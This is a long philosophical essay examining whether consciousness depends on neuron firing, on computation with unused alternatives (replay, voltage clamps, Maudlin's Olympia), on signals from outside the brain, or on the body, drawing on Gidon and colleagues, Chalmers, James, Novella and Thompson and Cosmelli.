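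That inference is open to doubt, because the waking hemisphere may just have kept memories that the whole brain formed while both halves were working. Blackmon replies that the hemisphere would then be misremembering, or remembering the experience of a different conscious thing. But this is a problem only if the hemisphere, rather than the patient, does the remembering.

### If the neurons have to trigger one another

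The obvious way to avoid counting scattered neurons as minds is to require that activity spread from neuron to neuron, as well as follow the right pattern. Under this requirement, neither the de-integrated brain nor a collection of neurons in unconnected heads has any experience.

Blackmon objects that spread makes no difference to any neuron, because an impulse has the same effect whether it comes from a neighbouring cell or from the computer. He imagines that the neurons stay in their normal places while the computer drives them and barriers keep them from affecting one another. Then the computer stops and the barriers vanish, all in an instant, and the neurons go on firing exactly as they would have done otherwise. If consciousness requires spread, someone has just become conscious, although no neuron has changed its state or behaviour.

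She wouldn't notice either, because the computer has put her neurons into the same states that normal life would have, including whatever changes store memories. She would be sure she had been awake all along.

Blackmon compares her to a woman in San Francisco who becomes a widow the moment her husband dies in New York, though nothing about her body changes. He thinks it would look like magic if consciousness came and went in this way. Someone might reply that impulses from different sources always leave slightly different physical traces, but they would then have to show why traces too small to affect firing should matter to experience.

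The comparison with the widow isn't quite fair, because an event on the other side of the country changes her status, whereas spread is a relation among the brain's own parts. Suppose ten actors with earpieces repeat lines from a recording, so that they seem to be arguing. Each says only what they would have said in a real argument, but a real argument also requires people to respond to one another, and there is nothing magical about that requirement. A defender of spread can say that consciousness likewise belongs to the whole brain and depends on how its parts affect one another, even if no single part is different.

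But if the actors took out their earpieces halfway through and happened to carry on with the same words, nothing much would seem to begin. Yet a person's experience is supposed to begin when the computer stops driving the neurons. Anyone who requires spread has to explain why changing the causes of some events, but not the events themselves, should have such a large effect.

### Whether the signals carry the mind

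Blackmon suggests, in what he calls loose speculation, that the mind may belong to the neurons together with the signals that pass between them, or even to the signals alone. Philosophers have assumed that it belongs only to the neurons. If it belongs to the signals alone, conscious thought is "pure energy, appropriately channeled".

The first version improves on the simple demand for spread. If the signals are part of the conscious thing, an intact brain and a de-integrated one have different parts, so it is no longer surprising that only one is conscious. But this difference would not change what any neuron does, so the woman in Blackmon's example would still say the same things before and after her experience began.

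The second version is harder to defend because neurons do more than transmit signals. Blackmon reaches it through functionalism about neurons, arguing that if any material will do as long as it performs a neuron's function, and that function is to transmit signals, then only the signals matter. But whether a neuron fires depends on the balance of its inputs, and the strengths of its synapses reflect its history. An optical fibre transmits signals but has neither of these properties.

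"Pure energy" is also a strange description of the signals in a brain, which are charged particles crossing membranes and chemicals crossing synapses. If neurons were 2,000 kilometres apart, the same message would be an electrical spike, then a pulse of light in an underground cable, then a chemical. For most of the message's journey, part of the person's mind would be in that cable.

The move to signals also would not get rid of overlap, though Blackmon hoped it would. A working brain has a vast number of signals, and leaving out any one of them would give a collection almost exactly like the full one, with nearly as good a claim to be the mind. This is the same problem Unger raised about the droplets in a cloud.

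## Replayed activity and whether unused alternatives matter

A television can show any programme a station broadcasts. Suppose engineers record the voltage on every wire during a news bulletin, then attach a device to each wire that forces it through the same voltages again. The bulletin reappears and stays on screen even if someone changes the channel or pulls out the aerial. Unlike a television playing the bulletin from a disc, which still responds to whatever signal arrives, the forced television can show only that bulletin.

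In principle, scientists could do the same to a brain. Such a replay can leave every cell and synapse in place, but the brain loses its alternatives. Normally its neurons would fire differently for a red light than for a green one, whereas during the replay the colour makes no difference. Philosophers call facts about what a system would have done with a different input or state "counterfactuals". Losing these alternatives shouldn't matter if consciousness depends only on what neurons actually do, but it may matter a great deal if consciousness depends on computation.

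### Recording a brain and playing it back

*Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2022) retells Zuboff's story with extensions of real laboratory techniques. A woman presses a button when she sees a green light, while equipment records every spike in her brain. The experimenters then replay the recording using voltage clamps, which measure each neuron's voltage and inject whatever current is needed to bring it to a target. Physiologists have already replayed a recorded spike into one side of a squid's giant synapse, and the cell on the other side responded almost exactly as it had to the original. Replaying the activity of a whole brain is far out of reach. The largest electrode array had 65,536 channels when the paper appeared.

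Gidon and colleagues start from the hypothesis that the firing of neurons causes consciousness. After each step, they ask whether the woman still experiences green.

| Step | What the experimenters do | What answering "no" implies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Force every neuron through its recorded activity | Something besides firing matters |
| 2 | Also block every synapse in the brain, using light | Events at synapses matter even when they don't affect firing |
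| 3a | Also cut the visual cortex free, leaving it in place | A scalpel matters although blocking the synapses did not |
| 3b | Take the visual cortex out of the head | Distance matters |

The woman presses the button every time, because the replay also drives the neurons that move her finger. Anyone who answers "yes" throughout has no obvious reason to object to further cuts, and ends up accepting that single neurons scattered around the world can together see green. Rejecting that conclusion means giving up the hypothesis. Gidon and colleagues think it is hard to justify giving it up after step 1, because the clamps have already replaced the function of the synapses.

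Many people do change their minds later. *How much can we change the causality of the brain and keep consciousness?* (2022), a SelfAwarePatterns blog post, reports a Twitter poll by the neuroscientist Anna Schapiro about a similar experiment, in which a person waves at herself in a mirror for 30 seconds. Of those who replied, 70 per cent thought she would see herself waving during the replay, but 28 per cent thought so once the synapses were blocked. The figure was 24 per cent with the neurons in different laboratories and 11 per cent with their firing in the wrong order. The post defends answering no once the synapses are blocked, because the person could then form no memory of the episode and would seem to have blacked out. But a person can have an experience and then forget it. Some sedatives leave patients able to talk during a procedure that they can't remember afterwards.

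Gidon and colleagues also consider what theories of consciousness imply about the thought experiment. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. Gidon and colleagues find nothing in the theory that rules out a conscious scattered brain, since the clamps could reproduce the whole broadcasting pattern. A defender of the theory could reply that broadcasting means sending information to regions that use it, and that no region of a scattered brain uses any information. Theories that locate consciousness in the brain's electromagnetic field can allow it to last until step 3, when removing tissue changes the field. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is gone by step 1, because the clamps prevent the neurons from influencing one another.

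A replayed heart would still pump blood, even if none of its muscle cells affected any other. Gidon and colleagues ask why a replayed brain should be different. One possible answer is that pumping only requires the blood to move, whereas other activities depend on how the result comes about. If someone enters 3 + 4 on a calculator whose display is forced to show 7, the right answer appears but the calculator hasn't added anything. The comparison with the heart therefore supports the idea that a replayed brain would be conscious only if consciousness is more like pumping than like adding.

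Gidon and colleagues describe replay as a decisive way to find out whether consciousness requires neurons to affect one another. But the result seems hard to interpret, since the woman presses the button either way. They suggest that visual prostheses might provide clues. Electrodes in the visual cortex already give some blind people visual experiences, and if neurons must affect one another for consciousness, adding more electrodes could eventually make the experience poorer. But if the electrodes reproduced the normal activity perfectly, the patient would describe a normal view whatever she was experiencing.

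### Five simulated neurons

In *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) shifted their focus from neurons' firing to computation. They simulated a tiny visual system in which two input nodes represent the relay between the eyes and the cortex, and five identical neurons, *a* to *e*, represent the cortex. The neurons form a ring in which each receives signals from the three before it, and none fires without input.

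Green light switches on both input nodes, which make *a* and *b* fire. Together, *a* and *b* set off the other three neurons. Red light switches on only the node for *b*, and blue light only the node for *a*. Neither neuron can set off the rest alone, so all five fire only for green. Few people think five simulated neurons see green, but readers who believe consciousness requires a larger or different computation can substitute that computation.

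Gidon and colleagues recorded the voltage of all five neurons under green light and replayed it in two ways. A feedforward replay overwrites the neurons' activity, whatever they are doing. A feedback replay works like a voltage clamp, injecting current only when a neuron's voltage differs from the recording. The table shows the feedback version.

| Light | Clamps | Neurons that fire | Current from the clamps |
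| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green | Off | All five | None |
| Red | Off | Only *b* | None |
| Blue | Off | Only *a* | None |
| No light | Replaying green | All five | Replaces the missing input to *a* and *b* |
| Red | Replaying green | All five | Replaces the missing input to *a* |
| Green | Replaying green | All five | None |

The last row is the important one. The clamps are on, but the neurons already match the recording, so the clamps have nothing to correct. The neurons fire and affect one another exactly as they do in the first row. Yet if the light had been red, all five would still have fired. Gidon and colleagues therefore describe the clamps as a "counterfactual eraser". They argue roughly as follows:

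1. Suppose that carrying out this computation makes the subject conscious of green.
2. A system carries out the computation only if it would respond differently to other colours.
3. With the clamps on, it would respond to every colour in the same way, so it no longer carries out the computation.
4. So switching on the clamps changes or ends the subject's experience.
5. But under green light, the clamps do nothing to the neurons.
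6. So doing nothing to a brain can change or end an experience.

Gidon and colleagues find this conclusion paradoxical and take it as a reason to doubt that consciousness arises from computation. The simulation makes the argument easier to follow, but it isn't evidence about consciousness, and its result follows from how a voltage clamp works. The case in the last row would probably never occur in a living brain, because neurons are noisy and the same light never produces exactly the same activity twice. Gidon and colleagues accept that the clamps would have to inject current almost constantly to cancel the new noise and put back the old. But the argument only requires a perfect match to be possible, and a computer program can repeat itself exactly.

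The fifth step depends on what it means for one neuron to make another fire. On a simple version of the philosopher David Lewis's account, one event causes another only if the second would not have happened without the first. With the clamps on, neuron *d* would have fired even if *a*, *b* and *c* had stayed silent, so on this account the clamps interfere with cause and effect. Gidon and colleagues instead explain causation in terms of mechanisms, and everyday judgements seem to favour their account. For example, a footballer whose shot goes in has scored, even if a team-mate was standing on the line ready to tap the ball in if it stopped.

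The row with no light also complicates the first step of the 2022 thought experiment, which was meant to remove cause and effect between the neurons. If the woman's brain started in the same state as in the recording and its synapses worked, her neurons could still make one another fire, and the feedback clamps would mainly have to replace the missing signals from her eyes. The clamps would have to produce all the firing only once the experimenters blocked her synapses. The people in Schapiro's poll who changed their answer at that point may therefore have had a better reason than the 2022 paper suggests.

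Gidon and colleagues compare their clamps to a device the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined in 1969. The device sits in the brain of a man called Jones and will make him commit an immoral act if he hesitates. He doesn't hesitate, so it stays idle, and Frankfurt concludes that Jones is responsible even though he couldn't have done otherwise. If the clamps replaced the device, a computational functionalist might have to say that Jones acted voluntarily but with less consciousness than usual, or none.

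### Why a computation needs alternatives

A functionalist could avoid this conclusion by rejecting the second step and treating a computation as just the sequence of states that actually occurs. But such sequences are very easy to find. In 1988, Hilary Putnam, who had helped to found functionalism, argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton (a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them). If he was right, a rock runs any program that a mind runs.

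Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out Putnam's method for finding an automaton in a rock. From 12:00 to 12:07, the rock's exact physical state keeps changing and, Putnam argues, never repeats, so one can treat each minute as a different state. To find an automaton that alternates between states A and B, one labels the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes A and the others B. Under these labels, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA. Different labels could give any other sequence of seven states.

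Chalmers replies that a system must satisfy every rule of the automaton, including those it never uses. A push-button lamp, for example, has two states, on and off, and two possible inputs at the end of each minute, a press or no press. If the lamp is off at first and someone presses the button six times in a row, it goes through off, on, off, on, off, on, off, the same pattern as the rock. We can count a tap on the rock as a press, and grant that the rock passes reliably through its seven states whether or not anyone taps it.

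| Present state and input | What the rule requires | Lamp | Labelled rock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off, press | On | On | On |
| On, press | Off | Off | Off |
| Off, no press | Off | Off | On |
| On, no press | On | On | Off |

The rock matches the lamp on the actual run but breaks two of the four rules. If nobody had pressed the button at the end of the third minute, the lamp would have stayed off, while the rock would have gone into the state labelled "on". The clamped neurons fail in the same way, because they would follow the green sequence whatever the light.

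Chalmers found that even this condition admits too many systems. Suppose someone records the button by cutting a long notch in a stick for each press and a short one for each minute without a press. If the stick counts as "on" whenever it has an odd number of long notches, all four rules hold, although the stick is only a list of inputs. If we add a dial to supply any states that the inputs never lead to, the same method works for every automaton whose outputs the system gets right.

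Chalmers therefore requires the states to have separate parts, as the state of a brain consists of the states of its neurons. Each part must correspond to a different region of the physical system, and the next state of each must depend on the other parts in the right way. The only systems he could find that meet these requirements trivially are ones in which every part keeps a record of all the others. With three parts, such a system triples in size at every step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large. He accepts that these systems shouldn't count either and that his definition needs a further condition to exclude them.

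It also allows one object to carry out several computations at once. Campero and colleagues describe a device that performs the logical operation AND or OR depending on how the next device uses its output. Chalmers accepts that one computer running two suitable programs could have two minds. Shagrir thinks such cases threaten the claim that the right computation is sufficient for a mind.

Without Chalmers's condition, nearly everything, including the rock, would compute nearly everything. But the condition also means that idle devices such as the clamps can stop a brain from carrying out a computation. Campero and colleagues report that the philosopher Colin Klein explains the difficulty by saying that computation depends on what could have happened, while consciousness presumably depends only on what does happen.

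### Maudlin's idle machinery

In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) had already reached a similar result by asking how little a machine could do and still run a program. He begins with Klara, a clockwork computer running a program that supposedly produces an experience, such as a toothache. Klara's memory is a row of water troughs, each full or empty. At each step, the machine checks one trough. A table of rules then determines whether it fills the trough, empties it or leaves it alone, which internal state it enters and which trough it moves to next.

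Anyone who knows how the troughs start out can work out every step in advance. Maudlin rearranges the troughs in the order Klara will visit them, using pipes to join two troughs into one wherever Klara would return to the same place. He then builds a second machine, Olympia, whose main working part is an arm that travels along the row and fills or empties the right troughs. The arm does this whatever the troughs contain, so by itself it is like the television that can show only one bulletin.

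Maudlin restores the alternatives by adding a copy of Klara for each step. A block of wood jams each copy in the state Klara would be in at that step. Each trough has a float, connected by a chain to the block. If a trough held the wrong amount of water, the float would move and pull out the block, and that copy of Klara would take over. On the planned run, every trough holds the expected amount, so the floats stay still and none of the copies moves. But Olympia would now respond correctly whatever the troughs contained, so it is running Klara's program.

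Maudlin argues that three claims can't all be true:

- Anything that runs the right program on the right data has the toothache.
- Nothing has the toothache unless it performs a nontrivial computation.
- Two systems with the same physical activity over a period have the same experiences during it.

The first claim implies that Olympia has a toothache when the copies are attached. The second implies that the arm alone has none. The third implies that the two cases cannot differ in this way, because the physical activity is the same in both.

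Removing so much clockwork might seem like a major change, so Maudlin also describes smaller ones. Someone could hang a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy, without touching them, so that the gears would jam if the wooden block came out. The chains could also slowly rust until they would snap if pulled. On the computational view, the toothache stops once the chains are too weak, even though every run is exactly like the one before.

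Maudlin applies the same reasoning to brains. Suppose two recordings of a person's brain activity match spike for spike, but between them someone cut a synapse that played no part in the activity either time. A computational functionalist would have to allow that the person may have been conscious only the first time, which he thinks contradicts everything known about brains and experience.

Maudlin is arguing against the claim that running the right program is enough for consciousness. His argument doesn't depend on water and clockwork being the wrong materials. He says that for all he knows, suitable troughs and hoses could have toothaches, and he leaves open whether a silicon brain could be conscious if its parts affected one another as neurons do. In his view, Zuboff's scattered neurons don't refute the claim that running the right program is enough, because cutting the connections changes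 the program.

### Whether an idle part can matter

Functionalists can reply that dispositions, or facts about what a thing would do, are physical facts. A car with working brakes and a car with a snapped brake cable can travel down the same road identically, but they differ physically, as do a rusty chain and a sound one. If Olympia's toothache depends on her chains, there is still no mental difference without a physical one. Functionalists who reply this way must reject Maudlin's stronger claim that experience depends only on physical activity at the time.

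Maudlin supports that claim with the example of a pinball table. Removing a few pins that the ball never goes near changes the table's layout but not the ball's journey. He thinks a toothache is like the journey, because it happens at a particular time and is complete while it lasts. He admits that intelligence and understanding seem more like the layout, because they depend partly on what someone could do. The functionalist's reply is consistent, but it doesn't explain why an experience should depend on parts that aren't used while it happens.

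A related reply is that a clamped brain has been physically changed, since every neuron now contains an electrode and an amplifier measures every voltage. Gidon and colleagues partly agree, arguing that the clamps become part of the rules for how the system moves from state to state. On that view, switching the clamps on does change the system, but the same puzzle remains.

If the clamps are outside the system, the brain seems to have kept its alternatives. A wine glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it wouldn't break if someone dropped the box. Similarly, a functionalist could say that the brain would still respond differently to red if the clamps were removed. The woman would then still see green when the clamps were idle. This may be the best reply to Gidon and colleagues, but it requires a principled way of deciding what belongs to the conscious system. This reply doesn't help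 with Olympia, whose spare copies are there to make her run the program.

Gidon and colleagues face the same question about their own alternative. They suggest that consciousness may depend on "natural counterfactuals", which come from the brain's composition, structure and dynamics and can't be erased without changing the brain. But clamps also prevent living tissue from responding as it naturally would. If clamps don't erase natural counterfactuals because the clamps are external, a computational functionalist can argue that they don't erase computational counterfactuals for the same reason.

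*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) proposes a stricter definition of computation. Alternatives count only if they belong to components that are part of the system's own causal structure, and a component that stays idle throughout the actual run doesn't qualify. This excludes Olympia's spare copies. The same condition excludes a mere replay, which has too few alternatives. It is less clear whether the feedback clamps qualify, since they inject nothing under green light but measure every neuron throughout.

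On this definition, Olympia has no toothache because her arm causes all the activity. Maudlin reaches a similar verdict because he prefers a functionalism of actual causes, which requires a state to come about in the right way. This view also gives plausible answers about the simulated neurons. On this view, idle clamps don't change the experience, but a feedforward replay ends it by preventing the neurons from affecting one another. The drawback is that running the right program, as Chalmers's condition defines it, is no longer enough for consciousness.

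### Deleting the alternatives one at a time

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, uses gradual change to argue that unused alternatives are irrelevant. He starts with a simple machine described by Alan Turing. A wheel with three positions turns by one position each second unless someone applies a brake, and a lamp lights in one of the positions. The machine's rules cover the brake being on or off, but if the brake stays off, the wheel keeps turning and the rules for braking are never used.

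Bishop then imagines a robot that looks at a red square and, by assumption, experiences red. Its program has many branches for other inputs. An engineer deletes the unused branches one at a time until the robot can only go through a single sequence. If the alternatives matter, the experience must change at some point, even though each deletion removes only a branch the robot was never going to use. Bishop finds this implausible and concludes that the stripped-down robot has the same experience as the original. But by Putnam's method, any ordinary object goes through a matching sequence. So if the original robot is conscious, everything else is too, and Bishop therefore rejects functionalism.

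Mallah's *The partial brain thought experiment* quotes a reply from Chalmers, who says that the deletions would plausibly also destroy the robot's beliefs, little by little. The robot would then not be a rational being who is completely wrong about its own experience, the result he considers implausible when neurons are gradually replaced with chips. Chalmers adds that it is hard to see how any physical property can affect consciousness, so dispositions are no more problematic than other physical properties. That is fair up to a point, but the firing of neurons at least affects what a person does next, whereas the unused branches affect nothing in the run.

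Bishop anticipated the objection that the final robot can't respond to its surroundings. He argues that if a fault made the first robot's camera send the image of a red square for ever, that robot would also stop responding to what was in front of it, but its program would run as before and its experience wouldn't change. This is true, but the faulty camera leaves the program's unused alternatives in place. Gidon and colleagues make the same distinction when they contrast the clamps, which limit what the brain can do with its input, with a pair of glasses that turn every colour green, which limit only the input itself.

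Mallah thinks Chalmers's reply isn't enough, because an engineer could delete alternatives in the robot's visual system and leave the parts responsible for its beliefs intact. In his own reply, Mallah imagines removing parts of a brain while feeding the remaining parts exactly the signals they would have received. It would be strange if the person's whole consciousness vanished at one step, or if it stayed complete until the last neuron was removed. So presumably it becomes more and more partial.

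If part of a brain were removed and its output supplied artificially, the rest of the brain wouldn't notice. Mallah gives the example of someone adding 23 and 45 in her head while an experimenter replaces the part that adds the units with an artificial source of the same output. The rest of her brain works out that 2 and 4 make 6 in the tens column and that there was nothing to carry. It believes it has added two two-digit numbers, but it knows nothing about 3 and 5 making 8. In the same way, a brain without its visual system could still believe that it saw things.

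Mallah argues that, for a computationalist, a component that can only go through a fixed sequence is no better than a missing one, so Bishop's robot gradually loses its consciousness without being able to tell. Bishop could object that this comparison assumes that alternatives matter, since the component is still there and still does what it always did on this run. But Bishop's argument relies on a gradual loss being implausible, and Mallah has described one that seems coherent.

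Mallah recognises that opponents of functionalism can use the same reply against the argument from gradual replacement, by saying that only the remaining biological part of a half-silicon brain is conscious. The reply helps less with Gidon and colleagues' clamps, because someone could switch them on for the whole brain at once. A computational functionalist who counts the clamps as part of the system would then have to accept that an entire experience had changed or ended while every neuron carried on as before.

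## Incoming signals, the body and the surroundings

A rebuilt television with power still shows no programme until a signal reaches it. The programme comes from a studio, and the set only turns the signal into light and sound. If brains work the same way, rebuilding one restores only a receiver, and consciousness comes from somewhere else.

Most people who compare brains with televisions don't mean that the brain is a receiver. But rebuilding a brain couldn't rule that out, because a repaired receiver would also start working again.

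### The brain as a receiver

In *Human Immortality*, an 1898 lecture, the American psychologist William James accepted that thought is a function of the brain but denied that this makes life after death impossible. He thought physiologists had assumed that the brain produces consciousness as a kettle produces steam, without considering other kinds of function. A prism transmits light from elsewhere and changes its path, and the trigger of a crossbow releases a string that was already under tension.

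He suggested that consciousness exists independently of brains and that each brain lets a limited part of it through. A brain lets a great deal through when fully active and very little when asleep. On this view, when a brain dies, its stream of consciousness vanishes from this world but the source remains. A blow to the head can still make someone unconscious.

James argued that science establishes only that brain activity and consciousness vary together. The claim that the brain produces or transmits consciousness adds a metaphysical hypothesis, and nobody can explain in detail how either process would work. This is a fair point about production, but the transmission theory also needs a source of consciousness outside the brain, which it doesn't explain either. James considered this source an advantage, because consciousness would not have to begin from nothing in every new brain.

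Aldous Huxley popularised the idea by describing the brain as a "reducing valve". The 2026 paper *A bioelectromagnetic hypothesis of chronic primary pain* still uses it, but acknowledges that it is a minority position.

The neuroscientist David Eagleman gave the receiver analogy a modern form in his book *Incognito*. Someone in the Kalahari who knows nothing about radio finds a transistor radio in the sand. She discovers that pulling out the green wire stops the voices and pulling out the black one garbles them. After many careful experiments, she concludes that the wires produce the voices. Eagleman says that present science can't rule out that the brain is like the radio, but he doesn't claim that it is.

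### Whether damage could rewrite the plot

The neurologist Steven Novella replies in *The Brain Is Not a Receiver* (NeuroLogica Blog, 2014) that the parable leaves out the most important evidence. Damage to a radio affects the volume, the clarity or the choice of station, whereas damage to a brain can change what a person thinks. Some patients come to believe that impostors have replaced their relatives, apparently because the relatives no longer evoke the usual feelings. Others feel that one of their hands acts by itself, or that they have an extra arm. A seizure can make someone hear a particular piece of music. A television would behave like this only if an engineer could change a comedy into a drama, or rewrite a character's lines, by altering the wiring.

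Novella adds that the receiver view is unnecessary. He imagines a fairy who lives in the wall and makes the light bulb glow whenever someone flips the switch. The electrical circuit already explains the light, even though nobody can prove that there is no fairy. A defender of the receiver view could say that every mental function has its own signal and its own receiving circuit. Novella thinks such a brain would have all the circuitry it needs to produce the mind unaided, so the signals, like the fairy, would add nothing to the explanation.

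Novella's argument is strong if the supposed signal contains finished thoughts, as a broadcast contains finished programmes. It is weaker against James's main proposal, which compares consciousness to white light and the brain to coloured glass. If the glass supplies all the colour, damaging it should change the colour, so someone who takes this view can accept every case on Novella's list.

But if the brain supplies everything that distinguishes one thought from another, the signal accounts only for the fact that there is experience at all. James wanted it to explain more. He believed that some mediums knew things about their visitors that the mediums couldn't have learned through their senses, and he suggested that this knowledge came ready-made from beyond the brain, which would require a signal with content.

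The table compares what the different views would lead one to expect.

| Possible finding | The brain produces consciousness | The brain receives finished thoughts | The brain shapes a formless consciousness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Injuries change particular beliefs and feelings | Expected | Surprising | Expected |
| Someone knows facts that never reached her through the senses | Surprising | Expected | Surprising |
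| Neurons fire in ways that no known physical cause explains | Surprising | Expected | Possible |
| A rebuilt brain regains consciousness | Expected | Expected | Expected |

The second row offers the clearest test. A new television can show today's news as soon as someone plugs it in, because the news comes from outside. A person who wakes from a month-long coma doesn't know what happened during it. If coma patients regularly woke up knowing the result of an election they had missed, the receiver view would deserve much more attention. More than a century after James's lecture, psychical researchers have not found an effect of this kind that others can reliably repeat.

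### What the signal could be

A suitable metal box silences a radio by blocking its signal, so one could test whether consciousness depends on an outside signal by looking for a shield that makes people unconscious. Rouleau and Cimino (2022), in *A Transmissive Theory of Brain Function*, propose that electromagnetic fields from outside the head cause a limited part of brain function. They cite evidence that copper shielding weakens the brain's alpha rhythm. But weakening this rhythm is far from making someone unconscious, so ordinary radio waves are a poor candidate for the signal behind consciousness.

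Rouleau and Cimino also concede that if the brain were a damaged receiver, the production theory would still correctly predict the effects of damaging and repairing it. To tell the theories apart, they suggest growing brain tissue in the laboratory and exposing it to fields like the earth's, with and without a drug that stops neurons from firing. They acknowledge that nobody has formally tested the transmission theory.

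Even if the proposed experiment showed that outside fields influence neurons, it wouldn't show that the fields transmit consciousness, since coffee also influences neurons without transmitting consciousness. Rouleau and Cimino themselves cite experiments in which dead brains, preserved in alcohol and formaldehyde, amplified some electromagnetic frequencies more than others, so a brain can evidently filter a signal without anyone being conscious.

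In *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, the physicist Sean Carroll argues that physicists would already have found any field strong enough to affect the brain. This counts against a reply that a defender could make, that the broadcast uses an unknown kind of field. Physicists have tested their theory of particles and forces at energies up to about 10¹¹ electron volts per interaction, whereas the chemical reactions in living things involve less than 10². For an unknown field to affect the brain, the theory would have to fail at energies over a billion times lower than the highest at which it has been tested.

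Page (2020) objects in *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings* that there is almost no direct evidence that known physics fully describes conscious beings. The most precise tests come from particle colliders, not from brains. Carroll accepts that he can't be certain, but asks anyone who proposes an exception to say exactly how the equations would change.

Simpson (2024), in *Cosmopsychism and the Laws of Physics*, argues against Carroll that the cosmos as a whole could have mental properties without any change to the known laws. If the receiver view takes this form, physics can't refute it, but physicists would then find the same things in a brain whether or not it was receiving anything.

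The philosopher F. C. S. Schiller, whom James quotes with approval, said that no evidence for materialism could affect his version of the receiver theory, and he regarded this as a strength. On his account, an injury that makes someone unconscious has blocked the passage of consciousness, and if she recovers because other parts of her brain take over, consciousness has made itself a new passage. Because the theory fits both outcomes, neither supports it. If the receiver view is testable, the evidence is against it, and if it is safe from refutation, it predicts nothing that the production theory doesn't.

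### A vat that turns into a body

If consciousness does not arrive by broadcast, the closest thing a brain has to a television signal is the activity in the nerves from its eyes, ears and body. Philosophers often imagine a brain kept alive in a vat, like the one in Zuboff's story, with a computer sending it the same signals those nerves would. Many conclude that the person's experience would be normal, and so that experience depends only on the brain.

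Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, asked what it would take to build a vat for a living brain. The vat would need fluid to cushion the brain and carry away waste, and a pump to deliver oxygen, glucose and many other substances. It would have to adjust the supply to each region from moment to moment, because active neurons need more blood. Most of the brain's activity starts within the brain, so an outside controller couldn't work out the brain's needs in advance. The brain and the vat would have to regulate each other, as a brain and a body do.

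The artificial signals are even harder to arrange. Whenever the brain sent a command to move its missing eyes, the equipment would have to change the signals in the optic nerve to match. Following Daniel Dennett, Thompson and Cosmelli argue that nobody could store the right response to every possible sequence of movements, and that even the fastest computer couldn't calculate them all in time. They think the best solution, and probably the only one, is to give the brain real sensors and moving parts that it controls.

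By then the vat maintains itself, senses its surroundings and acts on them. Thompson and Cosmelli call it a surrogate body. It needn't be made of flesh, because they require only that it be organised like a body. Their argument is therefore compatible with substrate independence, but they challenge the assumption that the relevant organisation lies entirely inside the skull.

Unlike a television's, a brain's incoming signals depend on what it has just done. A broadcast travels in one direction, so an engineer can test a television with a recording. A recording of a brain's incoming signals would fit only if the brain did exactly what it had done the first time, which is very unlikely because neurons are noisy.

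### Causing an experience and being part of it

Critics can accept all of this engineering and still deny that the body is part of an experience. They can say that the body only causes the experience, as a hot pan causes a burn.

In *Behaviorism Revisited*, the philosopher Ned Block criticised Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë's theory, which explains seeing through how movement changes sensory input. He considered a major part of it a kind of behaviourism, which explains the mind in terms of behaviour. He later argued that bodily skills cause visual experience without being part of it. He thinks the same experience would occur if the right brain state came about without a body, even through chance movements of particles. Prinz (2006), reviewing Noë's book *Action in Perception*, likewise concluded that vision and action are connected only as cause and effect.

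Prinz also points out that nobody has found cells outside the brain whose activity varies with experience, and that people can feel pain in a leg they have lost. Thompson and Cosmelli reply that studies linking brain cells to experience use people who are already awake. Comparing brain activity in someone seeing a face and someone seeing a house may reveal what makes those experiences different, but not why either person is conscious at all. The deep brain structures that seem to matter most for being conscious are also closely involved in regulating the body.

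Andy Clark uses an argument about speed to defend the view that experience arises in the brain alone. Experience may depend on groups of neurons firing within a few milliseconds of each other, and perhaps only processes inside the brain are fast enough for that. Thompson and Cosmelli answer that light passes through the eye much faster than neurons can build up coordinated activity. In any case, the general state of being awake, which they most want to explain, changes slowly.

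They also compare a brain without a body to a stomach without one. Even if the stomach goes through all its normal internal states, they say, it isn't digesting anything. But digestion by definition involves food, which comes from outside the stomach, and the two sides disagree about whether experience similarly involves something outside the brain. A toothache seems much less like digestion than seeing a tree does, because it doesn't seem to require anything beyond the person who has it.

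Thompson and Cosmelli concede that identical brain states might always go with identical experiences, even if nobody could ever separate a brain from a body of some kind. Their main conclusion is that a scientist who ignores the body can't explain why the brain is in the state it is in. Block's claim is about which physical state is enough for an experience, so both could be right. People stay conscious for a few seconds after their hearts stop, which suggests that a heartbeat supports experience in much the way a television's power supply supports its picture.

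### Dreaming without a signal

A dreamer can see a beach while lying in a dark room with her eyes shut and most of her muscles paralysed. Her experience can't consist in exploring a beach, because there isn't one. Dreaming isn't perceiving, as Noë could point out, but it is still an experience. Dreams are therefore strong evidence that vivid visual experience doesn't require current movement or signals from the eyes.

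Dreams don't show that experience can occur without a body, because the dreamer's heart, lungs and hormones are all working and her brain is helping to regulate them. Thompson and Cosmelli count dreaming among the activities that depend on a living body. Dreams also don't show that a brain that had never received any signals could have experiences, because the dreamer has years of waking life to draw on. A television with no aerial can show a recorded film, but a dreaming brain can also put together scenes that its owner has never seen.

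People who lose touch with their surroundings evidently have experiences at some times and not at others. Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, cite three studies in which people were repeatedly woken from non-REM sleep, which includes the deepest stages. Across the studies, the sleepers described dreams with definite content after 12 to 45 per cent of awakenings and said they had experienced nothing after 22 to 50 per cent. In a larger survey, the figure for no experience in the deepest stage was about 70 per cent.

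### Cortex cut off from the rest of the brain

Colombo and colleagues studied a much more severe loss of signals, which follows an operation called hemispherotomy. Surgeons treat severe epilepsy by cutting the connections between a diseased part of the cortex and the rest of the brain. The tissue stays in the skull with its blood supply, but it can no longer move anything or receive signals from the eyes, ears or body. In some patients it keeps a connection for smell. The patient remains conscious and can speak for the connected side, but nobody can question the disconnected side.

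Earlier brain scans had given conflicting hints. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* reports that, in two children, the pattern of activity in the isolated side resembled that of minimally conscious patients. A later study of more patients found that networks normally active in daydreaming still worked together, and raised the possibility of an "island of awareness" with experiences of its own. But the same networks can keep working together under anaesthesia and even in a coma.

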